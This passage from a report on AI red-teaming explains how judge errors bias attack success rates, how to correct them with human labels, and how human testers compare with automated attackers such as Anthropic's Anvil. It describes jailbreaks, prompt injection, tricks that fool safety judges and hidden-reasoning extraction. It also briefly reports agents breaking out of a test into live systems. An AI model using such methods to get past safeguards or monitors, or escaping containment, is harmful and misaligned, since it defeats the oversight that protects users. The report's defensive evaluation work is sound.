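Suppose 20 percent of attacks on the bank's assistant succeed in both English and Hausa. The judge wrongly flags 5 percent of failed attacks in either language, but it catches 90 percent of the successful ones in English and only 50 percent in Hausa. The bank would see these rates:

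English: (0.20 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.05) = 22 percent

Hausa: (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.80 × 0.05) = 14 percent

The assistant is equally unsafe in both languages but looks safer in Hausa because the judge is less accurate in that language. The judge could also err in the opposite direction. If it counted 20 percent of the failed Hausa attacks as successful, perhaps because it mistook garbled replies for harmful ones, the observed rate would be 26 percent.

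A judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still produce attack success rates that aren't comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both targets and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. The observed success rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge raises more false alarms on one target and misses more successes on the other. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack method.

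False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If only 1 percent of attacks succeed, the English judge will flag about 6 percent as successful, and 85 percent of those will be false alarms. A developer could then fix most of a model's real weaknesses and see little change in its score.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the bank knows the judge's error rates, it can turn the formula around:

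true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For Hausa, this gives (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ (0.50 − 0.05) = 20 percent. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

To find the error rates, people label a sample of replies that the judge has also scored, ideally without seeing its verdicts. Sensitivity comes from the replies they label as successful attacks, and the false-positive rate comes from the rest. These estimates are uncertain, and that makes the corrected rate uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance, which in this section's terms is

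variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

Here r is the observed rate over n attacks, t is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. The labelled sample contains m₁ successful attacks and m₀ failed ones. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side.

Suppose the bank runs 5,000 attacks in each language and has people label a separate random sample. The alternative is to ignore the judge and use the share of successes in the human sample:

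| Method | Margin with 200 labels | Labels needed for a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| English judge, corrected | ±4.1 points | About 415 |
| Hausa judge, corrected | ±9.4 points | About 3,800 |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | About 680 |

With the English judge, the bank needs fewer human labels. With the Hausa judge, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone, so the bank would do better not to use that judge. This is a problem because an automated judge is most appealing where people qualified to label are hardest to find.

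Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the whole interval to less than 10 points, but the corrected rate in that example is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more of whichever group, successful or failed attacks, adds more uncertainty. This works only if testers can find more replies of the kind they want.

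A newer method, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on the labelled sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment is small. In simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), PPI++ performed better than the older correction when judges were weak. However, it needs labelled replies from every target, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the test.

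### When the correction fails

The older correction fails if the judge can barely distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The formula divides by the difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, which is then close to zero, so a small error in either rate can greatly change the result. The formula can even produce a negative attack success rate.

Borrowing error rates from another language or model is a more tempting mistake. If the bank corrects its Hausa result with the English error rates, it gets

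(0.14 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 11 percent

That is about half the true rate, and less accurate than the uncorrected figure of 14 percent. Fiedler found a similar problem when comparing two models' answers to biology exam questions. The judges assessed one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, so using the same error rates for both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

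Error rates can also vary within a test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes the judge is equally reliable on all the pairs. In a red-teaming test, a labelled sample of 164 replies might include no responses to the rare attacks on which the judge is least reliable.

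Labelling only the replies that a judge has flagged takes less work, since most attacks fail, but it can't reveal successful attacks that the judge missed. In the Hausa example, the judge's success rate is 14 percent, of which 10 percentage points are real successes. Checking the flagged replies would remove the other four points and give a rate of 10 percent, which is half the true rate.

The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. If two reviewers disagree on one agent log in five, as they did in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, collecting more labels will make the estimate more precise without settling what counts as unsafe. For low-resource languages, labeling deflection, the third outcome in *TukaBench*, is also useful, because a correction that covers only success and failure can't show how many attacks the target didn't understand.

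### Shared blind spots

An automated judge may miss harm for the same reason the target model produced it. If neither model recognises a local slur in Hausa, the target will repeat it and the judge will mark the reply as safe. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) warns that few models cover languages like Hausa, so the judge is more likely to be the same model as the target or a close relative. Models also tend to overrate their own text. Of the 33 papers in that survey, 15 used judges from only one model family. Eight of the 33, including three that judged low-resource languages, reported no comparison with human or reference labels.

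Vishnubhotla and colleagues' test may include a case of a model favouring its own work. GPT-4o Mini wrote the financial and other advice and later, as a judge, gave all of those replies the same safety verdict in all six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of them unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges objected less often than Haiku, so the disagreement may instead reflect different definitions of "safe".

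Adding judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four trained judges with human labels. On some kinds of harmful request, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. For three of the four, each was 51 to 59 percent accurate overall but only 17 to 30 percent accurate on replies that the other three judges had all got wrong. If their errors had been independent, accuracy would have been about the same on those replies as overall.

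Those overall figures are close to the 50 percent that guessing would achieve on this balanced set, but they overstate how badly the judges perform in general. The researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, so every harmless reply in the set had been misclassified by at least one judge and was much harder to classify than an ordinary refusal would have been.

### Attacks that exploit the judge

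The same selection happens in a real test when an attacker tries many versions of a request and keeps any reply that the judge flags. If a judge has a 5 percent false-positive rate and the target refuses all 20 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

This assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If it makes the same mistake on every similar reply, extra attempts add fewer false successes.

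*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests an attack that makes up to 10,000 small variations of each request. Against one model, this attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for false alarms. Across all the models and attacks, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22 percent) to be harmful.

An attacker that uses the judge's score to improve its next attempt can make scoring errors worse, because it gets the same reward for fooling the judge as for breaking the target. The researchers found that harmfulness did not rise consistently with more rounds of improvement. Some models also make scoring harder by giving answers that sound harmful but are useless or false. Whether those answers should count as successful attacks depends on the test's purpose, since the model complied but gave no real help.

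Tricks can also lower the harm score that an automated judge gives a reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent, and other research in which attacks made judges mark every harmful reply as safe. Training a model against such a judge could make the model apologise more without making it safer.

Changing the judge is an easy way to detect possible scoring errors. *MultiBreak* (2026) scored the same multi-turn test with two newer judges, and for two of the target models the success rates differed by about 30 percent. A gap that large means that at least one judge is wrong or that the two define success differently, but people still have to read the replies to find out which.

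*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first. This makes it more likely that at least one is a real success, and if human reviewers find one, the developer can use it to fix the problem.

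## Human testers and automated attacks compared

Several studies have compared human and automated attackers, with conflicting results. Humans did better in the best-known study from 2025, but software did better in another study from that year and in tests that Anthropic reported in October 2026. The studies also differ in what counts as a human attacker, how many attempts each side gets and what each side can see, which probably explains much of the conflict.

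### A crowd against a search algorithm

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter its input or output, or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after replaying a fixed list of old attacks.

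The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used attacks that adapt to the defence. Some were automated, including a search algorithm in which a language model repeatedly revises the most promising attempts. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

The automated attacks alone broke most of the defences. Against two defences that add instructions to the prompt, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the automated search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and the search 96 percent. The search succeeded 71 percent of the time against the most resistant filter.

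Human testers succeeded in every case the researchers tested. They produced 265 and 178 successful attacks on the two prompt-based defences, 123 on the filters at their strictest setting and 69 on one of the hidden checks. These counts are not a reliable way to rank the defences, since a defence that attracted more participants would collect more successes.

Nasr and colleagues compared human testers with an automated search on a selected subset of scenarios and defences. The automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human testers collectively succeeded 100 percent of the time.

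A lot depends on the word "collectively". Imagine that each of 500 people has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given scenario. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3 percent

At least one person in this crowd would almost always succeed, even though nearly everyone in it would fail. It would take about 117 of these people to match an algorithm with a 69 percent chance of success. The real participants surely varied much more than these hypothetical ones, and a few experts may have produced most of the successful attacks.

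Running the search several times could narrow its gap with the human testers, depending on whether the runs are independent. Four independent runs, each with a 69 percent chance of success, would produce at least one success 99 percent of the time. But if the search always succeeds in some scenarios and always fails in others, extra runs would add nothing. The human testers succeeded in the scenarios where the search failed, so they found attacks that at least one algorithm had missed.

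The search's 69 percent success rate is lower than its rate against any single defence in the main tests, so the subset was probably harder for it or gave it less material to use. The 31-point gap may therefore not hold for the 12 defences in general.

The human testers' success is more impressive because they had limited information and feedback, whereas the automated search received the filters' confidence scores when it attacked them. Faulty scoring probably doesn't explain either side's successes, since the researchers checked all the attacks by hand.

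Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their study therefore offers little help to a bank deciding whether to spend its next $50,000 on people or on software. The results support their conclusion that companies can't yet rely entirely on automated attacks, but they don't show that people are better attackers in general.

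### Who chose to automate

Six months earlier, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) had reached a more favourable view of automated attacks in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They work for Dreadnode, which runs a free site called Crucible where people try to defeat protected language models, for example by extracting a secret. The study covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated any of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked only by hand.

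Each percentage is a share of user-challenge pairs, so someone who tried four challenges counts four times:

| How the user worked on the challenge | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 6,280 | 47.6% |
| By hand and with automation | 187 | 63.1% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |

Users chose their own method. People who can write a script to attack a model probably know more about models than the average visitor, and they cared enough about the challenge to write one. The median user sent 18 attempts across all challenges, and 41 percent of users never solved a challenge. Most of the casual visitors who gave up would count as failures of the manual method.

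The labelling makes this worse. Mulla and colleagues first marked sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. A session that ended after three requests therefore counted as manual, whether the user had lost interest or succeeded. For less obvious sessions, they used a trained classifier and then two language models. One model flagged 580 sessions as automated and the other flagged 881, so their labels must have differed on at least 301 sessions.

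Users who mixed the two methods count as automated in the headline figure, even though some may have found the answer by hand. Many of them may have turned to a script because they were stuck, so their lower success rate doesn't show that human involvement makes attacks less successful.

The paper raises another selection effect. People have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation may be concentrated on the hard challenges. By a rough calculation from the published results for each challenge, manual users would have solved about 48 percent if they had tried the same mix of challenges as the automated ones, which is almost exactly what they did solve. The choice of challenge therefore seems to explain very little of the gap.

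That estimate is sensitive to two challenges that nobody solved by hand. Without them, the figures are about 54 percent for people who worked manually and 71 percent for those who used automation. The remaining 17-point gap could be due to automation, skill or persistence, and the data can't separate them. Automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, but on more than half of the 30, fewer than ten people used it.

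Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. A program could therefore succeed in a much larger share of sessions than a person, even if each of its attempts was much less likely to work.

Whether this comparison is unfair depends on how long each attempt takes. A company can easily send a chatbot hundreds of messages, but tests on agents are slow, so a human tester who needs only eight tries has a real advantage there.

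When people succeeded, they were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated solutions. This is partly due to the same selection effect, since nobody bothers to automate the quickest challenges. Dreadnode offers automated red-teaming, so it has an interest in the headline result, though the paper is fairly open about these weaknesses.

A better experiment would assign people to a method at random, or have each person attack some challenges by hand and others with a script.

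### Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounty

Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The goal was for this method to match or exceed the "current collective abilities" of all the bounty participants. Anthropic expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

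Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a test in which an automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions that human bounty participants had used between April and September. Across the 24 combinations of question and classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

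The comparison was demanding because the system had to beat the crowd's best submission each time, not the average participant's. But the 24 results come from eight questions about biological weapons, and a weakness in one generation of a classifier may well survive into the next, so the results are weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be. The comparison doesn't cover chemical weapons, although the original goal included them.

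In November Anthropic published a longer account of the system, which it calls Anvil and runs on its own Claude models. Most of the further detail here comes from a report on that account by the Chinese technology site 智东西, *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

In one of the bounties, people worked for a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. They apparently found none for the remaining four, so any harmful answer Anvil got on those questions would have won. Getting one was not easy, since skilled people had failed, but the 23 wins partly reflect how little people had found.

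The contrast between hours and weeks is also somewhat misleading. The participants together worked 430 hours over seven weeks, or about 60 hours a week, which is roughly the work of one and a half full-time employees, while Anvil runs many attacks in parallel. The number of requests is a fairer measure of effort than elapsed time, and with the same number of requests, Anvil's jailbreaks were still more severe on average.

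The rewards may have given human testers little reason to perfect their answer to a single question. An earlier bounty, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, paid up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many topics. But Anthropic also compared universal jailbreaks, and Anvil's three were more severe than the two best human ones, both on average and in the worst case.

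#### Stronger attacks, fewer kinds

Anthropic then had Claude read samples of both sides' attacks and sort them into 54 strategies. Of these, 30 appeared in both sets of samples, 18 only in the human samples, and six only in Anvil's. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The median score was 0.65 for the strategies that only Anvil used and 0.38 for those that only people used.

Anvil's attacks were therefore stronger, but the human testers tried a wider range of strategies. Strong attacks matter more to a developer who wants to know how badly the current classifier can fail. For coverage, the 18 strategies that Anvil didn't use are a concern even though they mostly scored poorly, because an attack that is weak against this classifier might work well against its replacement.

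Capture-recapture, a method used to estimate the number of fish in a lake, would put the total number of strategies at 48 × 36 ÷ 30, or about 58, which leaves only four undiscovered. This estimate is almost certainly too low. Researchers can give Anvil some initial strategies, so part of the overlap may come from those. The count also depends on how Claude distinguished one strategy from another and on which attacks were sampled.

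#### Agents and hidden reasoning

Two further comparisons went beyond biology, and one of them involved agents. In the agent comparison, the target had to carry out hacking tasks in a simulated environment while its safeguards were on. Six tasks and four versions of the target made 24 combinations. Outside experts tried 22 and reported success in 11. Anthropic read the records and rejected nine of those successes because its definition of success requires the protected model to complete every step itself. Anvil succeeded in all 24 under that definition, and its first successes came within 0.5 to 3.5 hours.

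The experts' success rate was therefore either 50 percent or 9 percent, depending on the definition of success. The strict definition makes sense for measuring a safeguard, but a criminal wouldn't care which step the protected model had performed, and by that standard the experts did considerably better than Anthropic's count suggests. If the experts weren't trying to meet the strict definition, the nine rejected cases are also weak evidence of whether they could have.

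The other comparison tested whether an attacker could get a model to disclose reasoning that is normally hidden. Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. The timing of a first success is partly luck, and if successes arrive at random at a steady rate, these counts are compatible with a true advantage of anywhere from about 6 to about 9,000 times. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks by its 102,200th request, which is better evidence of its speed. The worst leaks Anvil and the human experts obtained were about equally severe.

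#### Who could repeat it

Anthropic built the attacker and the safeguards, defined success and judged the outcome. It may also have given Anvil better feedback than the human testers had. An older internal system lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores, which suggests that Anvil has them. Bounty participants don't normally see such scores.

A similar problem affected a related experiment, in which Claude and 28 human researchers devised ways to correct faults in a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap to perfect performance on deception, while the humans closed 20 percent. Claude could test and improve its methods, but the humans couldn't revise their submissions. Anthropic cautions against treating this as a direct comparison.

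Most companies currently couldn't run anything like Anvil. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, the safeguards blocked up to 97 percent of sessions, usually at the first request. A bank with ordinary access to Claude gets the version with safeguards. Anthropic also found that Anvil generally succeeds more often with a stronger model, consistent with the earlier finding that an attacker's ability relative to its target predicts its success rate.

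Automated attackers have also improved quickly. Anvil completed 118 of 124 hacking tasks, while Anthropic's previous best system completed 75 on a similar budget. Chawin Sitawarin, who wrote the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second*, is also a lead author of Anvil. The 69 percent figure from 2025 comes from one algorithm, so it is a poor guide to what software can do now.

Some evidence also comes from real users who tried to extract hidden reasoning. As Anthropic improved its classifiers, the share of attacks in a fixed test set that got past them fell from 31.5 to 0.4 percent. In real traffic, the success rate fell from 33.8 percent to zero on Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6 to 8.1 percent on Opus 5. Anthropic made other changes over the same period and doesn't attribute all of the improvement to Anvil. The Opus 5 figure suggests that real attackers were using methods the fixed set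 no longer covered.

### Gray Swan's public contests

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for the leading AI developers, has run a public red-teaming site called the Arena since September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that participants in the first contest jailbroke models from every developer. He recalled that they often jailbroke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

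Two years later, people took seven weeks to find one severe jailbreak in Anthropic's bounty. The bounty covered only the most closely guarded subject, so the tasks were very different. But Fredrikson also says models have become substantially harder to break.

Gray Swan relaunched the site for agents on 20 October 2026 with an indirect prompt injection contest. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Participants attack agents inside simulated environments. Gray Swan and outside firms first try to break out of these environments, and Gray Swan monitors the agents for signs of escape during the contest.

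The contest's rules require a human participant to operate each agent being tested. Anyone who ignores an agent that starts misbehaving is barred from the current contest and later ones. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the contest can't measure what software would achieve alone. It shows what motivated people can do to agents, but not whether an automated attacker would have found the same weaknesses sooner.

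According to Fredrikson, the best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, because the participant has to set up the material that the agent will come across. Kahn says fewer people are both able and willing to do this. Membership of the site's chat channel has stayed at about 15,000, but only because Gray Swan has worked to keep the community engaged.

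A contest held in 2026 may therefore draw a different crowd from one in 2024, even on the same site. If participants do worse than before, the models may be safer or the best attackers may have left. Fredrikson thinks newcomers without a technical background can become competent fairly quickly, and the new site includes training challenges for them.

### What counts as a human attacker

These studies define "human" differently. In Anthropic's test of hidden reasoning, the experts took a little over 27 hours to reach their first substantial leak. Their 102,200 requests over that time average about 63 a minute, so they were plainly using software to send them. Mulla and colleagues labelled a Crucible session as automated if it had more than 40 requests in any one minute. A successful attack by a skilled person running scripts would therefore count as automated on Crucible but as human in Anthropic's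 test.

This partly reconciles the results. In Crucible, people who used scripts beat those who didn't, while Anthropic's tests showed that a system able to plan its own attacks can beat people with scripts. Neither finding contradicts the 2025 result that 500 people together found attacks that one search algorithm missed.

The comparisons also differ in the unit they count. Crucible's figures describe individual users, Anthropic's use the best submission from a whole programme, and the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* counts a success by any participant. Such studies would be much easier to compare if they reported human results by number of participants and automated results by number of runs. A company could then see how many testers it needs to match a given automated attack.

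A comparison between human testers and automated attacks needs a common budget. Measuring it in hours favours software, which can run in parallel, while counting requests favours people who think for a long time between messages. A budget in money depends on wages and computing prices, which change every year. It would be reasonable to report all three. The testers and the automated attacks should also get the same description of the defence and the same feedback from it.

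### Agents, images, sound and other languages

Most of this evidence concerns text, and it says little about the areas where automated tools have the largest gaps:

| Comparison | Agents | Images or sound | Results for other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Yes, mainly prompt injection | No | No |
| Mulla and colleagues | A few models with access to tools | No | No |
| Anthropic, biological weapons | No | No | No |
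| Anthropic, hacking tasks | Yes, with the user as attacker | No | No |
| Anthropic, hidden reasoning | No | No | No |

Agents are the best covered of the three areas, but the two main results concern different problems. People did better at planting instructions for an agent to find, while Anvil did better at getting an agent to carry out a task that its developer forbids. None of the comparisons measured whether people or software are better at finding the mistakes an agent makes while trying to help, the kind of failure that SafeAudit and X-AgentRed look for.

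Software has long been better than people at attacking image recognition systems through small, calculated changes to a picture. Nasr and colleagues recount how researchers in that field found that simple algorithms that needed little computation could break defences far more effectively than any person could. A person has no practical way to work out thousands of tiny adjustments to pixels. These findings don't establish whether people or software would be better at choosing a photograph whose meaning is harmful, or at talking a voice assistant into something over the phone.

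Marx and Dunaiski's experiment with native speakers comes closest to a comparison in other languages. But its software couldn't react to replies, so the speakers were compared with something far weaker than Anvil or even the 2025 search algorithm. A fairer comparison would use software that writes its own attacks in Zulu and revises them after each reply.

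## Which gaps engineering can close and which need people

Dreadnode's researchers mostly attribute the weak testing of agents, images, sound and low-resource languages to a shortage of software. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which built PyRIT, argues that people will still be needed however good the software gets. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they are often discussing different tasks.

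### The case that the gaps are unfinished work

Most of the gaps come from a missing part that someone could build. An agent test may lack a working payment tool, and a Hausa test may lack a good translation. Developers have been adding such parts quickly since 2024. Attacker models also improve without effort from toolmakers, since a tool can switch to each new general-purpose model. People have to discover an attack only once, and software can then repeat it against every new model with just some computing time.

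In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say that Dreadnode's own system cuts red-teaming from weeks to hours. The user describes an objective in ordinary English, and an AI agent picks the attacks, writes and runs the code, scores the replies and sorts the findings by severity. The agent can draw on more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers. The transformations include translation, dialects, changes to images and audio, and attacks on an agent's tools, so the catalogue has something for every area where older tools are weak.

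A demonstration on Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 68 objectives, three attack methods and five ways of presenting the prompt. The red-teaming system made 7,727 attempts in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

The reported attack success rate of 85 percent is too high. It matches 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks, but the system labelled only 401 attacks (59.5 percent) as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones. The other 152 findings, all low severity, were apparently replies that the system had labelled as refusals. The model Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge, and the paper gives no error rate for its verdicts.

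The demonstration is good evidence that one person can now run a large text test in an afternoon. It provides no evidence about agents, images or sound, because the target was a chatbot that received only text. No one timed a team doing the same job by hand. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that, judging by their internal work, a full assessment would take days.

They also didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and that choice matters a lot with such a large catalogue. Pairing every method with every transformation for all 68 objectives would take

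45 × 450 × 68 ≈ 1.4 million attacks

At the demonstration's pace, running every pairing would take more than eight months. Many of the pairings make no sense, and a company could run many at once, but a person or a program still has to choose which ones to run. Dheekonda and colleagues accept that no fixed catalogue can guarantee complete coverage.

All three work for Dreadnode, which charges for the computing and storage that its platform uses, but they still leave the operator to decide what to test, how to interpret the findings and how much risk is acceptable. The objectives came from datasets that Dreadnode had already prepared, so the three hours don't include the time spent choosing which harms to test.

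### The case for people

Microsoft's red team relies heavily on automation but argues that red-teaming still needs people. By October 2024, it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team credits the automation tool PyRIT with letting it test far more than it could by hand, but warns against using such tools "with the intention of taking the human out of the loop".

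One argument for using people is that they can find harms nobody has listed yet. A safety benchmark measures harms its makers already had in mind, and a new model ability can create others. As models became more persuasive, one team wondered whether scammers could use them, so it connected a model to speech software and built a demonstration that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. An automated tool working through a list of known harms would have tried this only if someone had added it to the list.

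The setting matters too, because the same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, where a mistake could do much more damage.

People may also be needed to judge the replies that tests produce. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. In several operations, the team brought in specialists to assess replies that neither the team nor a model could evaluate. What counts as harm can also depend on local politics and culture, so testers may have to redefine it for each place.

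The team has also held long conversations with chatbots while playing people in distress, such as someone who has lost a loved one or someone who intends self-harm. A reply to a person in distress can be cruel even if it contains nothing forbidden. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that human testers are needed because software can't assess every kind of exchange people might have with an AI system.

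These arguments come from experience, not experiments. The paper doesn't compare people and software on the same task, and the red team that wrote it has an obvious interest in the view that red teams are necessary. The paper also dates from January 2025, before automated attackers such as Anthropic's Anvil.

### Attacking, defining, labelling and reviewing

"Keeping people involved" can refer to at least four jobs. Attacking means devising hostile inputs and reacting to the replies. Defining means deciding what counts as a failure, for example whether the bank's assistant may confirm that someone is a customer. Labelling means giving verdicts on individual replies, often to measure a judge's errors. Reviewing means reading the findings, deciding how serious they are and noticing problems the test wasn't designed to find.

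One of the Microsoft team's own tests shows how this work can be divided between people and software. To test whether an image generator would reproduce gender stereotypes, the team wrote prompts that mentioned jobs such as secretary and boss without giving anyone's gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A person had to think of the question, and people did the labelling, but a short script could have sent the prompts.

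Most of the team's other arguments also support a narrower conclusion than that people must attack:

| Argument | Job it supports | Does a person have to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities create unlisted harms | Defining | Perhaps, if people discover the harm by trying things |
| Risk depends on the product | Defining and reviewing | No |
| Some subjects need experts | Labelling and reviewing | No |
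| Harm depends on culture | Defining and labelling | Not if software can write the language well |
| Some users are in distress | Defining and labelling | Perhaps, until simulated users are realistic |
| Attacks can combine weaknesses across a product | Attacking | Less clearly than in 2024 |

In the operation in the last row, the team extracted private user data by exploiting several parts of a product in sequence, using injections that people wrote. This shows what skilled attackers could do at the time. OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test and into another company's live systems, so software can evidently combine weaknesses too.

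A person may still attack differently from an automated system. The *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), from the security nonprofit OWASP, compares human-guided and autonomous AI attacks on live cybersecurity targets. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attacker needed but did not eliminate it. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. These attacks targeted computer systems rather than a model's safeguards, but a bank that wants to know whether its monitoring would catch a careful intruder has a reason to include a person in the testing.

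Microsoft has since asked outsiders to do more than label. In July 2026, it announced the External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. One part of the alliance funds independent research at 18 university laboratories on six continents. The other is a network of specialists who can join red-teaming directly when Microsoft lacks knowledge of a language, culture or technical field. The company calls outside expertise essential "in many cases".

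Microsoft's reasons are mostly about knowledge, though, and a specialist could supply much of it by defining harms and labelling replies. The announcement reports no failure that an outside specialist found and software missed.

Under OWASP's guidance, people have plenty to do before and after an attack. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, covers agents and multimodal interfaces and sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, summarised the draft in July. In the planning phase, teams set objectives, assemble the right mix of skills and agree on rules. After the attacks, they work out what data was exposed and how severe each finding is.

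The draft's measures also include recall (a judge's sensitivity) and the false-positive rate, so this statistical requirement creates work for human labellers.

The backgrounds of the people involved also matter. Promptfoo quotes NIST guidance that links the quality of red-teaming results to the team's background and expertise, and recommends varied teams for finding flaws in different contexts of use. This is consistent with the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, in which the instructions given to an attacker model strongly affected what it found, though neither the guidance nor the experiment requires a person to type the attacks.

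A good objection to dividing the work this way is that people often learn which failures to define by attacking. Suppose a tester is trying to make the bank's assistant reveal a balance, and it refuses but explains which identity documents the branch staff rarely check, a failure nobody had listed. The tester would stop pursuing the balance and investigate the new failure, while software pursuing the balance would record a failed attack.

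A reviewer, or a second model instructed to flag anything strange, could notice the problem in the transcript, but would see only the conversations that the attacker happened to have. Anthropic's tests and the contest run by Nasr and colleagues scored attackers on goals set in advance, so they can't show whether people or software would be better at exploring without a set goal. Until someone tests this, a company has reason to let a few people explore its system freely and use software to repeat and vary whatever they find.

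### Agents

Most of what agent testing lacks is software, especially realistic environments. Building these takes a lot of specialists' time, 16,000 hours for DTap, but others can reuse much of the result. Software also attacks agents effectively when someone gives it a goal, as Anvil's results on hacking tasks suggest.

For some failures, agents even make labelling easier. Once the bank requires a manager's approval for any payment above $1,000, a program can check the payment records for violations, so nobody has to read a transcript.

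Writing the rule is difficult because it has to settle unclear cases, such as whether it covers two payments of $600 to the same person in one afternoon, or whether the assistant may send a customer's statement to their accountant. In Jung and colleagues' example, whether the agent should have emailed the internal report to a client depended on what the company wanted, and a description of the tools doesn't include that. A language model can draft rules, but someone at the bank has to accept them.

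Some disagreements that look like labelling errors are caused by missing rules. In the governments' joint test, for example, judge models and human reviewers disagreed about agents that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Instructions that covered this case might have prevented the disagreement. The reviewers would still have had to decide what the instructions should say, but only once, instead of correcting every verdict.

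Accidental failures need more human attention than they usually get. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most safety research assumes an attacker, although harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately seeks it. Systems such as X-AgentRed already search for accidental failures automatically, starting from a list of harms. The bank's complaints department could probably add to that list without attacking the system.

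### Images and sound

Software should close most of the gap in producing hostile images and recordings, because it can already make many of the necessary alterations automatically.

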